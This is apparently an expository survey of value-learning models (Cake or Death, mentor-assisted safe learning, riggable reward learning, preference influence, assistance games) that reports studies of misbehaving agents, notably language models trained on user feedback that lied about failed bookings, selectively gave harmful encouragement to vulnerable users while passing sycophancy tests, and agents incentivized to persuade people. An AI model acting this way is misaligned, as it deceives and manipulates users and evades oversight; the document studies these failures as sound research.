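We can test this in Cake or Death by taking away the companion and giving the agent a harmful experiment instead. The experiment reveals the truth, but does harm H if "cake" is right. If "death" is right it does no harm that counts, because hurting people is not wrong by that utility function. Experimenting and then acting on the result is worth

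(1 − p)(1 − H) + 3p

At even odds, the experiment is worth 2 − 0.5H, while killing three people immediately is worth 1.5. The agent therefore performs the experiment when H is below 1 and kills the three people immediately when H is above 1.

A penalty for killing wrongly removes that second result but makes the agent more willing to experiment. If L is at least 2, killing at even odds is worth no more than baking (0.5), and the experiment is better than both as long as H is below 3. The penalty therefore triples the maximum harm the agent will do to find out whether killing is wrong.

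The harm enters the calculation multiplied by 1 − p, which is the agent's belief that it is harm at all. So the less sure the agent is that hurting people is wrong, the less its experiments seem to cost. Large rewards have a similar effect. If acting correctly on the "death" theory earns B instead of 3, the experiment is better than baking whenever

p > H ÷ (B + H)

With H = 100 and B = 3, the agent must be 97% sure of "death" before it will experiment. With B = 1,000,000, which might represent a cure for millions of people, it only needs to be about 0.01% sure.

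The 2016 claim is therefore true only for some priors and reward sizes, both of which the designer chooses. A designer could assign probability 0 to every utility function that approves of such experiments, but then the protection would come from that choice and not from the POMDP. A companion also helps because the agent can ask it a harmless question instead of experimenting. Asking is better if c < (1 − p)H, so at even odds with H = 0.5, the agent will ask if doing so lowers its reward by less than 0.25.

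### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The 2016 agent at least knows how dangerous each action would be under each utility function. A learner that does not know this has to find out, but the usual mathematical guarantees for such learners assume that they can make mistakes safely.

Learning theorists measure a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a good policy. They typically prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose Ruth's robot makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 tasks and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, which is excellent if the mistakes are misfiled letters. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of burning down the house, the chance that the house is still standing is 37% after 10,000 tasks and 0.004% after a million.

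*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still available from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet this definition, because it is doing as well as any agent could from there. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The theorem assumes only that the environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever.

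One such event is the agent's own destruction. The agent has to keep trying everything, because any course of action it neglects might be the best one in some environment it cannot rule out. It therefore eventually destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. For a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would usually mean that something had crippled it.

An optimal POMDP agent will never try an action that looks dangerous enough under its prior. But its caution is only as good as that prior. If one of two doors leads to paradise and the other to disaster, and the agent considers each door equally likely to be the good one, it can only guess unless someone who knows tells it which is which.

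### Learning from a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that has such a person, whom they call a mentor. In each round the agent sees a description of its situation, called an input, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of its payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

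The agent must be able to apply advice about one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the payoff, m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and K is a constant. If the mentor would take an action in situation x′, taking it in a similar situation x is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x.

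This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are divided into many small sections, each with two actions, only one of them safe, and no pattern from section to section. An agent that seldom asks will not have asked about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but there are so many that together they are almost certain to end in catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with a perfectly safe mentor, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows if the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero.

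The picture improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple in one of two technical senses. The class may have finite Littlestone dimension, or it may have finite VC dimension while the inputs are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions the policies can reproduce. The algorithm then does two things:

- it gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer;
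- before following a policy, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if even that one is too different.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one can be. The total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both go to zero as the number of rounds N grows.

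The questions taper off slowly, however. If it takes d numbers to describe a situation, the bound on questions grows roughly as N^((4d+1)/(4d+2)), where N is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is 100,000 questions when d = 1 and about 720,000 when d = 10. Describing Ruth's kitchen would take far more than ten numbers, so the bound would be higher still.

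This model is only about avoiding disaster, and a robot that avoids disaster may still be useless. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) added ordinary reward. Their agent acts in an MDP with some irreversible steps and no resets. They compare it with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows their own path, so falling into a trap counts against the agent even if it acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent's loss comes partly from reaching worse situations than the mentor does and partly from acting worse than the mentor would in the situations it reaches. They bounded each part and showed that the average loss and the rate of questions both go to zero.

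They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The bounds are barely better than constant asking when situations are complicated, and the agent needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. It must also see the full state, an assumption that Abel and colleagues dropped. If Ruth leaves her papers out on Mondays because of a meeting the robot doesn't know about, two evenings can look identical but call for different actions, and the robot would have no reason to think the second was unfamiliar.

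### Planning for the worst

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is closer to the 2016 agent. It has a prior over models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule, but it picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among its most probable models, rather than the highest average reward across all of them. To select those models, it adds them in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds β. It defers to a mentor if even the best worst case is zero. Otherwise it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor's policy looks better by more than a random margin.

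Suppose the pessimistic agent faces Cake or Death with β = 0.9 and has a mentor but no "ask" action. At even odds it has to keep both utility functions, and since baking and killing each have a worst case of 0, it defers to the mentor. It kills only once p, the probability that "death" is the correct utility function, exceeds 0.9, because it can then drop "cake" from consideration. The ordinary agent kills whenever p is above 0.25 if it has nobody to ask.

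Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, and imagine a twin of the true world that is identical until E occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Until E occurs, no observation can count against the twin without counting equally against the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the twin among its models and gives a worst-case value of zero to any plan that would cause E immediately. It does something else, or defers. If w is the twin's prior probability, the chance that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

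(1 − β) ÷ w

The designers do not have to define the catastrophe or even be able to recognise it, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden acts. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in 100,000, β must be above 0.9999999 to keep the chance below 1%. The agent is just as reluctant to cause an unprecedented benefit, and the theorem does not protect against harms that have a precedent. The theorem also requires the true world to have positive prior probability, and Cohen and Hutter concede that the agent's calculations are intractable unless its class of models is very simple.

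*Learning People's Preferences While Acting on Them* warns against relying instead on a supervisor who watches and intervenes, for example with an off switch. A person might never take a dangerous sequence of actions by accident, yet fail to recognise one when an agent begins it.

Sometimes nobody is available to ask. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the agent either abstain for a reward of 0 or follow an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Their algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and abstains where the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. They proved that an agent that always acts in the first round, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret, and that if every input is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that goes to zero. Abstaining is a good option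 for Ruth's papers, because leaving a pile alone earns 0, but not in Burning Room, where the object may burn while the robot does nothing.

### Whether language models ask

Language-model agents face a similar decision when a user leaves something out of a request. They usually have no explicit belief p or cost c, so researchers measure the agents' behavior. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. Every task lacked some information, and the agent had a tool for asking the user.

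| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | — |

Newer versions of all three have since come out. A low rate of asking is not always a fault, because an agent may find the missing detail in a file or make a harmless guess. Late questions are harder to defend, because an answer that arrives halfway through the work comes too late to improve the first half. The exception is when the agent needed to do that half to discover what to ask.

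*LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks, provided a simulated user who could restore it, and had a language model judge the questions agents asked. Among trials with questions, the judge found that GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38%, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, it found too little clarification in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those where the agent also failed the task. Poor questions may have caused some of these failures, but harder tasks could also lead to both poor questions and failure.

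*AM-Bench* (2026) adapted 48 tasks to compare models in different harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and run its tools. The same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's, so a model's habit of asking may not carry over from one product to the next. The benchmark also measures how much a clarification could have helped, which is close to the value of information and a better standard than the number of questions asked.

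Training can reduce the number of questions a model needs to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask a simulated user questions before an agent starts a software task. The training rewarded questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. CLARITI matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

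Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. The POMDP agent can always ignore an answer, but a language model may be unable to ignore what it has just read.

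## Preferences and answers the agent can influence

Ruth's answer may depend on how her robot asks. If it says "Shall I file these as usual?" when she is tired, she may say yes to end the conversation, even though she wants the papers left alone. The robot has then changed her answer but not what she wants. If it files her papers every evening for a year, though, she may forget her own system and come to want them filed. A model can handle leading questions correctly and still give the robot a reason to change what Ruth wants.

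### Which parent to ask

An agent can also steer its learning by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child earns a reward of 10 if it learns the banker reward function and 1 if it learns the doctor one.

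In general, a learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

This scores each history by the reward functions the agent would hold at the end of it, much as Dewey's formula does. Whether the child can exploit that depends on what it believes about its parents:

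- If it knows that they agree, but not on what, the process is *uninfluenceable*. A fact about the family settles the right career, and asking either parent reveals it.
- If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is *riggable*. The child picks its own reward function by picking a parent, so it asks its mother.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is *unriggable* but still influenceable. The child has an even chance of each answer whomever it asks, so it cannot push the result one way on average. But when the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides its career.

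Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if one can write it as

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the environments the agent might be in. The environment fixes how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with, Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R, is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. This is close to Armstrong's earlier conservation of expected ethics.

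Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is true in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. But its reward functions may be ones nobody would have chosen. For the child whose parents answer independently, the correct function when both would say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. When they would disagree, it is an even mix of the two. A child who hears "banker" from its mother considers these two cases equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is the banker function.

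A worse fault of riggable processes is that they can lead an agent to make a choice that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, and the child knows what each parent will say. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet this choice is a loss under both reward functions, since the child could have had 10 instead of 9 by the banker function and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor function. An agent that plans optimally with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. For any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions among the answers makes the agent do so. If an agent with a riggable process avoids such choices, it is only because of the particular rewards at stake.

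A chess example shows why it is not enough for a process to be unriggable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. The process is unriggable because the probability that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stronger rule from 2015 would forbid this, because if the coin lands heads and the agent plays white, the swap changes the probability of "white should win" from 1 to 0.

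### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also built the career example as a small grid. The agent starts with money one square to its north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west, and the mother two squares east. Collecting the money earns 10 under the banker function, collecting the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function, and every step loses 0.1 under both. A standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it visits first, and stays at 50–50 if it visits neither. A second agent, which they call counterfactual, treats the mother's answer as correct whether or not it visits her. They trained both agents by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, and judged the true value of each agent's actions by the mother's answer.

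| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own count | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
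| Both the same, at even odds | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent knows what its mother will say, but it still walks to her and back because it values the money at the full 10 only after she has answered. In the second row, it knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. It avoids them both, so its reward function stays half banker and half doctor, and it values the money at 5. Armstrong had described both faults in Cake or Death, where an agent gave up reward to hear an answer it could predict, or refused to hear one.

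The third row shows how an unriggable process can cause harm. The father is nearer, so the standard agent saves two steps by asking him. Half the time the parents disagree, and the agent collects the wrong object and ends with −0.3. When they agree, it ends with 5.2, so its average is 2.45. Only the bottom row describes an uninfluenceable process, where the two agents behave alike.

### Asking what someone would have said

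The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy. Suppose a robot must follow whatever Ruth writes on a card an hour from now. The robot can satisfy this instruction if it fills in the card itself. If it must instead follow what she would have written if nobody had switched it on, filling in the card doesn't help, because what the robot writes isn't evidence of what she would have written.

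To build this into any learning process, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The correct reward function is then the one the agent would have learned in environment μ if it had followed π₀. This definition does not depend on the agent's actual actions, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

The remedy leaves the designer with the difficult choice of a default policy. In the gridworld, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition, but the father's would have been correct if the default had been to walk to him. The agent also needs to know what would have happened under a policy it did not follow. Ruth might never have thought about filing if she had no robot to do it, so "what she would have written" may not cover the tasks she bought the robot for.

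People who make a learning process uninfluenceable also give up the power to correct it later. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

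### When the hidden-utility model is safe

The agent of Abel and colleagues has an uninfluenceable learning process if no action can change the utility function u in the hidden state and the agent interprets observations using the same probabilities it uses to predict them. The history is then only evidence about u, which was fixed at the start, as the formula for an uninfluenceable process requires.

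The agent may still influence the answers it gets. At even odds, as before, a neutral question that Ruth answers correctly four times in five is worth 0.3 to her robot. Suppose the robot instead asks a leading question, and Ruth says "file" with probability 0.95 if she wants that and 0.70 if she does not. Hearing "file" raises the robot's belief that she wants it only to 0.58, and the leading question is worth 0.125. The robot has no reason to lead her, because it allows for the effect of its own wording when it interprets her answer.

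As with the forged message, the second condition fails if the robot has learned from experience how often leading questions get the answer "file" but interprets every answer as if it had asked neutrally. It expects to hear "file" 82.5% of the time and to then value filing at 0.6, so it expects the leading question to earn about 0.5. It will therefore prefer the leading question, which actually earns 0.125. Its belief in "file" after hearing the answer averages about 0.70, when it should average the initial 0.50, so the process is riggable.

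An uninfluenceable learning process can still be incorrect. A robot that expects the same answers to a leading question as to a neutral one, and interprets them the same way, has no incentive to choose the leading question. But if it happens to ask the leading question, it will learn the wrong thing.

### Changing what people want

The first condition, that no action changes u, fails if u represents what a person wants and the agent can change that. If u were instead a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, the agent could not change it by talking to people. The definition of a POMDP allows actions that change u, because the transition function covers u along with the rest of the hidden state.

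Cake or Death could include one more action, persuading, which makes a companion who wants cake want death instead and has no effect on one who already wants death. Persuading earns no reward itself. The reward for each action depends on the state in which the agent takes it, so killing after persuasion is certain to earn 3. Asking first is still worth 2, and killing at once 1.5.

An agent that judges its actions by the companion's current preferences therefore persuades the companion to approve of killing, and then kills. Discounting doesn't favour asking, since asking and persuading each take one extra step. The penalty L for killing when killing is wrong doesn't prevent this either, because the companion already approves by the time the agent kills.

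If persuasion works with probability f on a companion who wants cake, the agent can try persuasion first and ask afterwards. Without discounting, this plan is worth 2 + f, so even a one-in-ten chance of success makes it better than only asking an honest question.

A designer can prevent this by keeping a record of the companion's initial preferences in the hidden state and judging every action by those. Persuading and then killing is now worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, no more than killing at once, so the agent asks. The initial preferences never change, so the process is uninfluenceable again. But the agent also ignores preference changes it didn't cause. If a companion who wanted death thinks it over and comes to want cake, an agent that judges actions by the initial preferences will still kill three people.

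### Whose preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of this problem, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. Each θ in Θ is a state of the person's mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the agent's action.

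In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but being shown them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. No policy is best by both reward functions. The same numbers could describe a course of exercise that Bob dreads until he starts it, and many people would then want the system to go ahead. So the designer cannot decide from the mathematics alone whether to serve Bob's initial preferences or his later ones. Carroll and colleagues say that adding θ to the state does not solve the problem for the same reason, since someone still has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each action.

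They compared eight ways of deciding. Each has a cost.

| Which preferences judge the agent's actions | Cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The agent gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves afterwards |
| Those the person had at the start | The agent may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
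| Those the person would have had at each moment without the agent | The agent can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| Those of each moment, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Those of the moment, with no planning beyond the next step | Some harmful influence works in one step, and the agent is less capable |
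| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| All sets the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

An agent judged by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by changing that person's preferences, but it can still change the person as a side effect of pursuing them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him in it.

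In Cake or Death, an agent that plans only one step ahead has no reason to persuade, because persuading brings no reward in that step. But neither does asking, so if the agent considers cake and death equally likely to be right, it kills at once.

Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of problems under preferences of the moment, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if the agent can permanently change someone's preferences and then get a higher average reward than the best it could get without the change. Suppose Ruth's robot gets a reward of 1 each evening for sorting her papers as she likes. It could instead spend five evenings, for no reward, convincing her that any order will do, and then get 1.5 each evening. Convincing her brings more total reward if the robot plans more than 15 evenings ahead.

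Shortening the planning horizon does not always remove the incentive to influence people, because some influence brings a quick gain and a later loss. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks now but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

The cautious option in the bottom row of the table permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, such as good teaching, but in the conspiracy example it permits only inaction. It also requires a definition of "doing nothing" for a system already in use. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the agent knows every reward function and how each action would change it, so better learning could not remove the difficulty they describe. They also acknowledge that their model gives people no direct way to rate changes in their own preferences, though such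 ratings might help to separate welcome influence from unwelcome influence.

Later papers differ on what to do next. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system that follows people's historical preferences drifts out of alignment as they and their society change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and governing how AI systems shape preferences over time. That seems right but incomplete, because whoever does the governing still needs a view of which changes are acceptable.

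### What language models learn from users' reactions

An agent can learn to influence people without an explicit model of their minds, as long as its reward depends on their reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users.

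Some tactics the model learned changed what users could report. When a booking tool failed, the model claimed the booking had gone through, because users tended to give bad feedback if it admitted the failure. Other tactics changed what users did. When users asked whether to try something harmful, the model left out the drawbacks, because in this simulation users who went ahead had a good experience and later gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues call this last setting unrealistic.

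Their most troubling result came from therapy-style conversations. They made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while it behaved properly with the other 98%. Standard tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, showed no change.

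The attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training mix made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the mix, though it did improve the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking.

These results came from simulated users and small models. The closest test with real people is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart and used its predictions as part of the reward for a Llama chatbot. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its scores for helpfulness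 and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often give a heart as they leave. This is mild compared with lying about a booking, and the study did not measure whether anyone was worse off, but it shows that training on real reactions can teach a model to elicit the reaction without improving its replies.

Real ratings also sometimes favour conversations that could harm the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of the chatbot Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. Approval was also above average when someone's beliefs had actually been distorted, but well below average when their actions or value judgements had been. People may notice a regrettable act more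 readily than a false belief. If so, their feedback would correct regrettable acts but reinforce false beliefs. The ratings cover whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

Whether a model targets particular users seems to depend on what it can infer about them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 forum posts about personal conflicts, half of them written by people the forum's readers had judged to be at fault.

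When the training hid users' goals, the model became more lenient with everyone. For every additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training, the share of at-fault posters it told they were not in the wrong rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. It could still distinguish at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before, but it used a lower threshold for endorsing either. When the training stated each user's goal, the model mostly targeted the validation-seekers, as in the 2024 experiment, and endorsed at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault.

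Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection when goals had been hidden. The endorsement rate for at-fault posters rose by 11 percentage points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no request. Abel and colleagues' agent would treat such a request as strong evidence of what this person wants, but the trained model had learned what pleased the average user, and the request had little effect on it.

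These experiments show that training on feedback can teach manipulation, but not that it is the main cause of sycophancy in existing models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the model's highly rated replies before that training. That condition does not always hold. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, the developers of these models trained them on prepared datasets, not on the reactions of users the models could influence.

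Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, likewise found only a weak preference for agreement in three sets of human ratings, often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. They found a larger effect from placing a profile of the user just before the question, which raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models that received no further training.

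## When the person knows the agent is learning

So far Ruth has been part of the robot's environment. But she knows that the robot is learning from her. She may file one pile slowly in front of it, although she would finish sooner on her own, because a robot that learns from watching her will spare her the next fifty piles.

An observation function can describe this behaviour if the designer knows how Ruth teaches, but it cannot predict how her teaching would change if the robot learned differently. Predicting that requires modelling Ruth as a second decision-maker.

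### From hidden goals to assistance games

Alan Fern and colleagues studied a helper of the older kind in 2014. In their hidden-goal MDP, the person's goal is a part of the state that the helper cannot observe. *NOPA* (2023) uses a similar structure for a home assistant whose reward is the probability that the current situation satisfies the person's goal, minus a penalty for its own action.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the person into a player. Their assistance game consists of:

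- S, a set of world states, which both players see;
- A^H and A^R, the actions of the human and the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of the next state given both actions;
- Θ, a set of possible preferences θ, which stay fixed during the game;
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), one reward function that both players share;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of the initial state and preferences;
- γ, the discount factor.

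Only the human sees θ. The human and the robot both know everything else, including P₀, and each sees the other's actions. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, without extra reward for either.

### Recovering the 2016 model

Suppose the designer fixes the human's policy as π^H(a^H | s, θ), the probability of each action given the situation and her preferences. The robot then faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). Its reward for action a^R is the average over what she may do:

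Σ π^H(a^H | s, θ) R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)

After seeing her act, the robot updates its belief by

b′(θ) ∝ π^H(a^H | s, θ) × b(θ)

Her policy therefore serves as the observation function O, though the state must also record her last action to match the earlier notation exactly. Abel and colleagues used this structure, with θ as the ethical utility function.

If the designer optimises both policies together, O is no longer given. The evidence an action gives about the human's preferences depends on what the human would have done with different preferences, and that is now part of the solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game still reduces to a POMDP with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Its single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule that specifies the human's action for every possible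 θ.

The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. With three human actions and ten possible preferences, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the human knows θ.

The coordinator also decides what each act will mean before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program real people this way. A person and a robot have to work out together what each act means as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in games that the same pair plays repeatedly.

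### A demonstration that teaches

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Her best act in isolation is to make two staples. A robot that expects her to do what is best in isolation will infer only that θ is below 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25, so the robot will make 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot will infer that she is indifferent.

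| The person makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. For any θ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), so making one of each is better once θ passes 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it remains better up to 51/92, or about 0.554. A robot that knows she does this still responds to each demonstration the same way, so neither player can gain by changing policy.

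Averaged over all values of θ, her teaching raises the total only from 69 to 69.27. Most people in this example have a clear preference, and for them the act that is best in isolation is also the best one for teaching the agent.

The gap between teaching and expert demonstration can be wider when there is more to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns which parts of a grid are valuable by watching a person steer it. The simulated expert steered to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher visited the other good areas too. Over 500 reward functions, the robot learned more from the teacher and lost less reward afterwards. However, the teacher's path was chosen to suit the robot's learning algorithm, an advantage most people would lack.

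### When the robot takes her too literally

A robot that does not expect to be taught can become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small structure, starting from two stacked blocks. If the person wants an L shape, the structure needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. If she wants the other shape, the next block must go at the side.

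The robot assumes that she picks at random among the moves that are best in isolation. If she wants the L, she will place a block at the side half the time, and if she wants the other shape she will always do so. When the robot initially gives the other shape a probability of b, a side block raises that to

2b ÷ (1 + b)

At b = 0.25 this is only 0.4, so the robot completes the L. If she placed a block on top, it would also complete the L. Whenever b is below one third, no move will get her the shape she wants, however rational the robot believes her to be.

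The robot does better if it expects the person to choose the move that shows her goal most clearly. If she wanted the L, she could make that certain by placing a block on top, so when she places one on the side, the robot can conclude that she wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fisac proved that, in a class of games they call action-separable, one round of this reasoning leads to an optimal pair of policies, and the robot identifies the goal in a single step.

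A robot that expects the person to teach it can do worse when she isn't teaching. If she chooses at random between equally good moves, the literal robot at b = 0.25 always builds the L and is wrong 25% of the time. The robot that expects a lesson is wrong whenever she wants the L and happens to start at the side, which is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge this risk but argue that this robot at least responds to what she does. Once she notices how it interprets her moves, she can get either shape, whereas the literal robot builds the L whatever she does.

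### Acting before the learning is finished

Many systems learn a reward function before acting on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers usually train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the agent to score well on it. Shah and colleagues compared this approach with assistance games in 2020. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Shah and colleagues argued for assistance because a single policy both learns and acts, so behaviours such as teaching and active learning can emerge without separate rules.

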